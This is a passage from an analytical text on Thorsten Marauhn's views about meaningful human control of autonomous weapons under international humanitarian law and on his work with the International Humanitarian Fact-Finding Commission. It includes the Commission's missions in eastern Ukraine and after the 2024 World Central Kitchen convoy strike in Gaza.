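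Marauhn's chapter "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law" appeared in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018), edited by Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer. PRIF lists it as "The Notion of Meaningful Human Control" and dates it 2019, but gives the same book and pages, so both titles refer to the same work.

Marauhn's chapter in *Dehumanization of Warfare* begins with the politics of terminology, which takes up about four of its twelve pages, according to the book's table of contents. Boutin, who cited the chapter, wrote that non-governmental organisations developed the term and several states then adopted it, although there is little agreement beyond the words themselves. Some people want control over the weapon as a whole, others over selecting and engaging targets, and others over each attack. A government can therefore endorse the term without giving up any weapon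 it owns, even though campaigners can read it as a ban.

The second subject was how time and place complicate targeting. Cruise missiles can already fly for more than an hour, but somebody chooses their targets before launch. The munition over the farmland sets out with a description of a target, and the facts on which the commander relied may be out of date when it finds a match. IHL can deal with this if commanders treat the length of the search as part of the decision to attack. A two-hour search over a road at harvest time is much riskier than a half-hour search over an empty stretch of sea.

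Marauhn then divided human control into cognition, which he linked to predictability, and volition, which he linked to intent. Criminal lawyers use the same pair, knowledge and will, to describe a guilty mind. In these terms, ICRAC's objection is that somebody who releases a weapon without being able to predict it has the will to attack but lacks the knowledge. A human at the controls does not always have that knowledge either. Boutin described "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a system too much, and pointed out that a soldier has little basis for judging a target that a computer has picked from millions of data points in a split second. She wanted people to make some of the important decisions when a weapon is designed, tested and bought, well before the moment on which Marauhn had concentrated in Geneva.

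His next heading, on value-based and discretionary decisions, ends with a question mark. The main example is proportionality, which requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, although the two have no common unit. Speakers at the 2015 conference doubted that a machine could ever do this. A commander could weigh them before releasing the weapon, for the whole area and period of its use. That is realistic at sea or in an empty desert, but much less so in a town where the number of people in a street changes by the minute.

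Marauhn concluded by proposing the "contextual application of the law" to meet the challenges of LAWS. Israel had proposed something similar in 2014, when it asked states to judge each system case by case and suggested limits on territory, targets and tasks. A contextual approach suits IHL, because the same munition can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. But each state would mostly be judging its own weapons. For that reason, several participants at the 2015 conference doubted the value of weapons reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, since some states had shown that they would ignore such limits. Even a vague international standard of control would give other governments a rule to cite when they object to a weapon.

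In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) made a different argument for human control. They opposed autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. Their epigraph, from Dostoevsky, is about the human wish for independent choice. The law leaves room for such a choice because it permits many attacks that it does not require. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript who is bathing in a river, but may also let him live. A speaker at the 2015 conference had raised a related worry, that a machine cannot refuse an order. Others replied that the law already includes enough ethics that a weapon only needs to be able to obey it.

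Marauhn's method does not answer this objection, since applying IHL more carefully does not produce mercy beyond what IHL demands. A commander can build in some restraint, for example by releasing only munitions that attack vehicles and never people on foot. But the commander makes that choice in advance about a whole category, and nobody looks at the man in the river. Still, a court cannot work out from the value of independent choice what the commander in the farmland case should have checked, and for that it needs rules of the kind that Marauhn wanted to apply.

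### Whether to write new rules

States talked for years without settling whether they needed new rules. In 2019 a group of government experts produced eleven guiding principles but, as Pacholska noted, could not agree on a definition of LAWS. According to the United Nations (2026), the group was still meeting in 2026 and had instructions to draw on legal, military and technological expertise.

States also disagree about whether any new rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

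Marauhn appears to have made no public statement for or against a treaty on LAWS. In July 2019 he held a seminar on LAWS for his students at PRIF. The listed topics included the possibility of a treaty, meaningful human control and the arguments against such weapons (University of Giessen, 2019).

His confidence in existing law leaves open whether states should adopt stricter rules, as the history of landmines shows. IHL already forbade soldiers to direct mines at civilians and held those who laid them responsible. States still adopted stricter rules under the CCW in 1996, on recording minefields and on mines that deactivate themselves, and many agreed the following year to ban antipersonnel mines altogether. A mine can kill someone decades after a soldier lays it. Autonomous weapons also act after a delay, though a shorter one, and states will have to decide whether a careful decision at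 release is enough or whether a human must be able to stop the weapon until it strikes.

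## The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, 2012–2026

Whether an attack was lawful often depends on facts that the two sides dispute, such as what the attacker was aiming at and what the commander knew. The IHFFC is a permanent body for establishing such facts. Marauhn was elected to it in 2011 and has been a member since 2012. He became first vice-president in 2015 and president in 2017.

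### Inquiry and good offices

The states that accept the Commission's competence elect its 15 members every five years, and each of these states may nominate one candidate. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Marauhn does not represent Germany, which nominated him. According to the Asser Institute, his colleagues in 2021 included legal scholars, doctors, judges, diplomats and senior military experts.

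Article 90 of Additional Protocol I allows the Commission to inquire into alleged grave breaches, which the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol require states to prosecute, and into other serious violations. The Commission can also use its good offices, or third-party help to the sides in a dispute, to restore "an attitude of respect" for these treaties.

An inquiry requires consent, which a state can give in advance by making a declaration. Any other state that has made one may then request an inquiry into the first state's conduct. The requesting state need not be involved in the war, according to the *Guide to Humanitarian Law*, a reference work from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Without declarations, a party to the conflict can still request an inquiry, but the other side has to agree. Charities and other private organisations cannot request one. In 1996 the Commission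 announced that it would also investigate in civil wars if the parties agreed. Kalshoven wrote in *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* that no government had objected.

Five members of the Commission and one person appointed by each side conduct the inquiry, and none of the seven may be a national of a party to the conflict. They can visit the site and look for their own evidence. They must disclose all evidence to the parties, which may comment on it and challenge it. Article 90 thus guarantees the accused state a hearing, which Marauhn had called for in his article on Iraq. The side that requested the inquiry pays for it in advance, and the accused side must repay half.

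The Commission reports its findings and recommendations to the parties to a dispute and may publish the findings only if all the parties ask it to. In *Fact-Finding in International Law*, Braverman (2026) defended this secrecy on practical grounds. Lawyers have to judge an attack by what the attacker knew beforehand, and armed forces are more likely to share that information if they are certain the report will stay confidential.

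The Commission has never carried out a formal inquiry of this kind. It classed both of its missions as good offices, for which Article 90 sets no procedure. It negotiated the terms of each mission with the organisation or government that accepted its help.

### Twenty-six years without a mission

Some of the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 wanted the Commission's inquiries to be compulsory, which others regarded as an intolerable intrusion on sovereignty. The negotiators settled on voluntary declarations. According to Braverman, many commissioners have said that states made the conditions strict to ensure that the Commission never became operational. Setting it up required declarations from at least 20 states, which took until 1991. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven later called the Commission a "sleeping beauty".

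In 2025 the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission told the United Nations that 78 of the Protocol's 175 parties had accepted the Commission's competence, most recently Andorra and Honduras. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council to have done so. Israel has not accepted it, and the United States has never ratified the Protocol.

Governments that have made declarations also have reasons not to use them. A state that accuses its enemy invites accusations against its own forces, and it cannot have the findings published unless the enemy agrees. A government that wants to influence public opinion would do better to ask for a UN commission of inquiry. Braverman counted 79 inquiries that UN bodies had authorised since 1963, of which only five had the express consent of the state where the investigators worked.

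The Commission therefore began to offer its services without waiting for a request. In October 2015 American aircraft attacked an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF contacted the Commission, which offered the American and Afghan governments an independent investigation. The United States declined and relied on its own military inquiry. Syria did not accept an offer about attacks on schools and hospitals in February 2016. The *Guide to Humanitarian Law* lists later offers over Nagorno-Karabakh, Ethiopia's Tigray region, Yemen and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, none of which had received a reply.

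### The explosion near Pryshyb

The Commission's first mission came at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which had unarmed civilian monitors in eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. According to the OSCE's *Spot Report*, six members of a patrol were travelling in two armoured vehicles on 23 April 2017, along a secondary road in separatist territory near Pryshyb, 34 kilometres north-west of Luhansk. At 11:17 an explosion wrecked the second vehicle, killing a paramedic and injuring the two others on board.

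Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, suggested the Commission's good offices, as it recounted in the *Report* of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The OSCE and the Commission signed a memorandum, a more detailed arrangement and a financial protocol, and each investigator signed a non-disclosure pledge. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and vice-president of the Commission, led the team. He consulted the OSCE's secretary general and chose the members from people the Commission had proposed.

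The team was to establish the facts through a forensic and technical examination, against the background of IHL. Its mandate did not cover criminal responsibility or accountability. The investigators read documents, interviewed witnesses, inspected the road, the vehicle and material from the site, and carried out a forensic medical analysis of the injuries. Evidence may have decayed or disappeared in the long time before they reached the site, and they stated their main findings with no more than "reasonable probability".

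The OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* identifies the probable cause of the blast as a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine with a pressure fuze. The mine lay on a slight bend, where a vehicle's rear wheels follow a different path from its front wheels. This would explain why the blast struck the rear right of the vehicle. Heavy vehicles used the road often, so the mine could hardly have lain there for months without exploding. Someone had probably laid it one or two days earlier, though the team did not rule out that vehicles had narrowly missed it for several days.

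The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had meant to hit the patrol. The monitors seldom used that road and had planned the trip late, and there was little opportunity to lay a mine while they were out. The team still found a violation of IHL. Civilians were known to use the road, and a civilian lorry sets off a pressure fuze just as a military one does. The indiscriminate effect of anti-vehicle mines there was therefore predictable, which made any recent laying of them unlawful.

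The team could reach this conclusion without knowing who had laid the mine. This made it easier to present to the OSCE, which included both Russia and Ukraine, and meant that neither country had to accept blame. Labbé's team presented its report to the member states on 7 September 2017. The OSCE published only the summary, and Braverman was refused access to the full report when she wrote about the case almost a decade later.

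### Russia's withdrawal and Marauhn's third term

Russia withdrew its declaration in October 2019. According to the *Guide to Humanitarian Law*, one of its reasons was a growing risk that unscrupulous states would abuse the Commission's powers. Until then, Ukraine, which made its own declaration in 1990, could have requested an inquiry into Russian conduct without further consent from Russia, but Russia can now refuse one.

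Braverman partly attributed the use of good offices in the first mission, in 2017, to Russia's failure to recognise the Commission's competence, but her own footnote dates Russia's withdrawal of recognition to 2019. A better explanation is that the OSCE could not request an inquiry because it is not a state, and no eligible state requested one. A formal inquiry would also have raised the question of whether Russia was a party to the war in Luhansk, which Moscow denied.

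Marauhn won a third term at elections in Bern on 19 November 2021. According to PRIF, 58 of the 76 states entitled to vote took part. The new members took office in March 2022 and re-elected him president on 28 March. He told the Asser Institute that the Commission had become more visible but that he wanted states to use it more often. The invasion of Ukraine had begun in February, and the Commission offered its services to the Russian and Ukrainian governments in March.

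States elected the next Commission in Bern on 20 November 2026. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Backed by 43 of 70 states* that Ukraine's candidate, Nataliia Hendel, won a seat. Algeria kept its place, according to Algérie Presse Service's *Algeria re-elected to International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. It is unclear whether Marauhn stood for a fourth term. The current members' term ends in 2027, when the new Commission holds its first annual meeting.

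### The convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli airstrikes on a convoy in the Gaza Strip killed seven people working with the food charity World Central Kitchen. Israel called the attack a grave mistake and dismissed two officers. On 4 and 8 April the Commission wrote to offer its good offices to the governments of the victims' countries: Australia, Canada, Palestine, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland, whose citizen Damian Soból was among the dead, accepted on 11 April.

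Marauhn and the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, signed a memorandum in Warsaw on 20 June. The Commission was to establish the facts of the incident and reaffirm the applicable law. The Polish government (2024) said it hoped for a quick and fair explanation and for help in restoring respect for the law.

A formal inquiry would have required Israel's consent. Palestine accepted the Commission's competence in 2018 but Israel never has, and Poland was not a party to the conflict. The mission therefore depended on reading Article 90 as allowing good offices without the agreement of the warring sides.

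Braverman thought the wording allows this. The paragraphs on consent refer to the power to "enquire", but the separate clause on good offices does not use that word. Since 2004 the UN General Assembly has also mentioned the two tasks separately in its regular resolutions on the Protocol, and from 2018 it noted the Ukraine mission with approval. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026) accepts the same reading and states that the Commission may use its good offices at the request of a party affected by an incident. Switzerland is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions and runs the Commission's secretariat.

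Braverman also set out a good case against the practice. The Commission's own rules mention good offices as a possible step after an inquiry. Françoise Krill, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wrote in 1991 that the Commission could not restore respect for the law without assessing the facts. If so, good offices include an inquiry and should need the same consent. The negotiators had set a strict requirement to protect sovereignty, and it is hard to believe that they meant to let the Commission avoid it by calling an investigation something else. Braverman called the practice a workaround but expected it to survive, because the ways of overturning it, such as an opinion from the International Court of Justice or a new treaty text, are all unlikely.

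The workaround also leaves the accused state with fewer guaranteed rights. In a formal inquiry, Israel could have appointed one of the seven investigators and challenged the evidence. Article 90 guarantees neither right when the Commission provides good offices to another party.

According to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025), the Commission delivered its confidential report on 18 October 2024. The Commission told the UN that the Polish government had approved of the report, but there is no public record of what the investigators found or whether Israel gave them any information.

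In August 2026 the Israeli military announced that it had ended its own investigation. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs expressed great disappointment in its *MFA statement* (2026). The ministry summoned Israel's ambassador and pointed to a parallel investigation by Polish prosecutors. It also called for adequate compensation for the families, according to Notes from Poland. World Central Kitchen condemned the Israeli account as "inconsistent with the full truth". Poland had received the Commission's report nearly two years earlier. The report may have informed what Polish diplomats said in private, but it had not settled the dispute.

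### Fact-finding as diplomacy

Marauhn would not necessarily count this as a failure, because he does not expect fact-finding to work like a trial. In 2021 he published a chapter called "Fact-Finding as Diplomacy" and set out his view in a short essay on the Völkerrechtsblog, *Less is More*. He wrote that there had never been so many commissions of inquiry, but that their results were very limited. They often could not reach the places, witnesses or documents they needed, and they had too little money and staff. He thought international fact-finding did have effects, but that these were political or diplomatic rather than judicial.

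Marauhn drew two practical conclusions for the Commission. After seeing the expense and administrative work the Ukraine mission required, the Commission adopted a policy of "exemplary fact-finding only", which suits studying a single incident better than a whole war. It also came to prefer good offices to formal inquiries. Marauhn supported this preference with a close reading of Article 90. He argued that "respect" is broader than compliance, and that "facilitate" means the Commission should encourage states to obey the law rather than force them to. He thought states valued confidentiality and expertise, and would be fairly open in a formal procedure if its outcome remained flexible.

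The essay mainly advised the European Court of Human Rights on cases between states. Marauhn wanted the Court to leave fact-finding to others and to give friendly settlements precedence over judgments. He also suggested a safeguard from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop an abusive request for an inspection.

Marauhn had led a research project on fact-finding in 2017 and 2018. Its description, the University of Giessen's *FILE*, said that human rights bodies had set up most of the recent commissions, sometimes with a remarkable lack of expertise in the law of armed conflict. It also said that many commissions had concentrated on accountability and neglected how fact-finding can build confidence between the warring sides. Braverman made a similar criticism of the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine, whose three original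 members were experts in human rights and criminal law but not in the law of armed conflict.

The diplomatic view of fact-finding is older than the Commission. The Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 created commissions of inquiry to establish the facts and calm tensions, if both governments agreed. This worked after the Russian fleet fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in 1904, having mistaken them for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of admirals found that there had been no torpedo boats, Russia paid compensation and the crisis passed. Because the admirals published their findings, the case supports Marauhn's argument for consent more than his argument for secrecy.

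Braverman credited the Ukraine mission with similar results. She argued that it eased tensions between the OSCE, Russia and Ukraine, helped the monitors continue their work, and made private talks about mines possible. She inferred much of this from the public summary. But on 28 September 2017, three weeks after the presentation, Russia's envoy to the OSCE publicly blamed Ukraine for the paramedic's death. His Ukrainian counterpart spoke of the "absurdity" of Russia's conclusions, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. The finding that nobody had targeted the patrol was probably more useful to the OSCE, which had to decide whether it could keep sending monitors out.

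Confidentiality makes most sense when the accused state takes part, because that state can then explain what its commanders knew, and perhaps change its practice, without public humiliation. If only the victim's government has agreed to the mission, secrecy may protect the accused state without securing its cooperation. Victims' families may also learn little from a confidential report. Marauhn's view partly addresses these problems, since other bodies can investigate in public and courts can punish the guilty. But in the Gaza case, Poland was still asking for a full explanation after its diplomatic fact-finding had ended.

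The need for consent also affects whose deaths the Commission investigates. Both missions began because an international organisation or a foreign government had lost somebody and accepted help. The Commission has since offered to assist the UN when warring parties attack peacekeepers, which is a sensible use of its experience. Most civilians killed in wars have no such organisation or foreign government to act for them, and their own government may have killed them.

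Supporters still think the Commission could do more, though its two missions in 35 years are too few to show whether they are right. *The Sleeping Beauty Has Awoken* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) suggested that the Commission could become a crucial tool for monitoring compliance with IHL. *Fact-finding in the age of distrust* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argued that it could play a vital role in restoring respect for the law.

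### Investigating a strike by an autonomous weapon

The Ukraine team could learn a great deal from a damaged vehicle and a stretch of road because a pressure mine is a simple device. An autonomous weapon would be harder to investigate. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) listed the Commission among the permanent bodies outside a state that can examine alleged violations, and discussed what such investigators would need.

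Fragments might identify the munition that hit the farmers' truck in the earlier example, but they would not explain why the weapon misidentified irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. To find out, investigators would want the weapon's digital logs and technical experts to interpret them. They would also need records of who had judged the weapon suitable for the area, and on what basis. Even with the logs, investigators may be unable to tell how software trained on data reached a decision. Bo and colleagues warned that this could make it hard to distinguish a design defect from a user's malicious intent or a state's systematic negligence.

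Good records could also make such a strike easier to investigate than an ordinary one. The United Kingdom has argued that automatic recording might improve accountability. But the attacking state would normally hold the records, and Bo and colleagues noted that it may not give outside investigators the same access as its own investigators. Without them, investigators could not easily apply Marauhn's argument about the decision to launch. If the Commission were working only for the farmers' government, it could examine the wreck but could not compel the other side to hand over its logs or orders.
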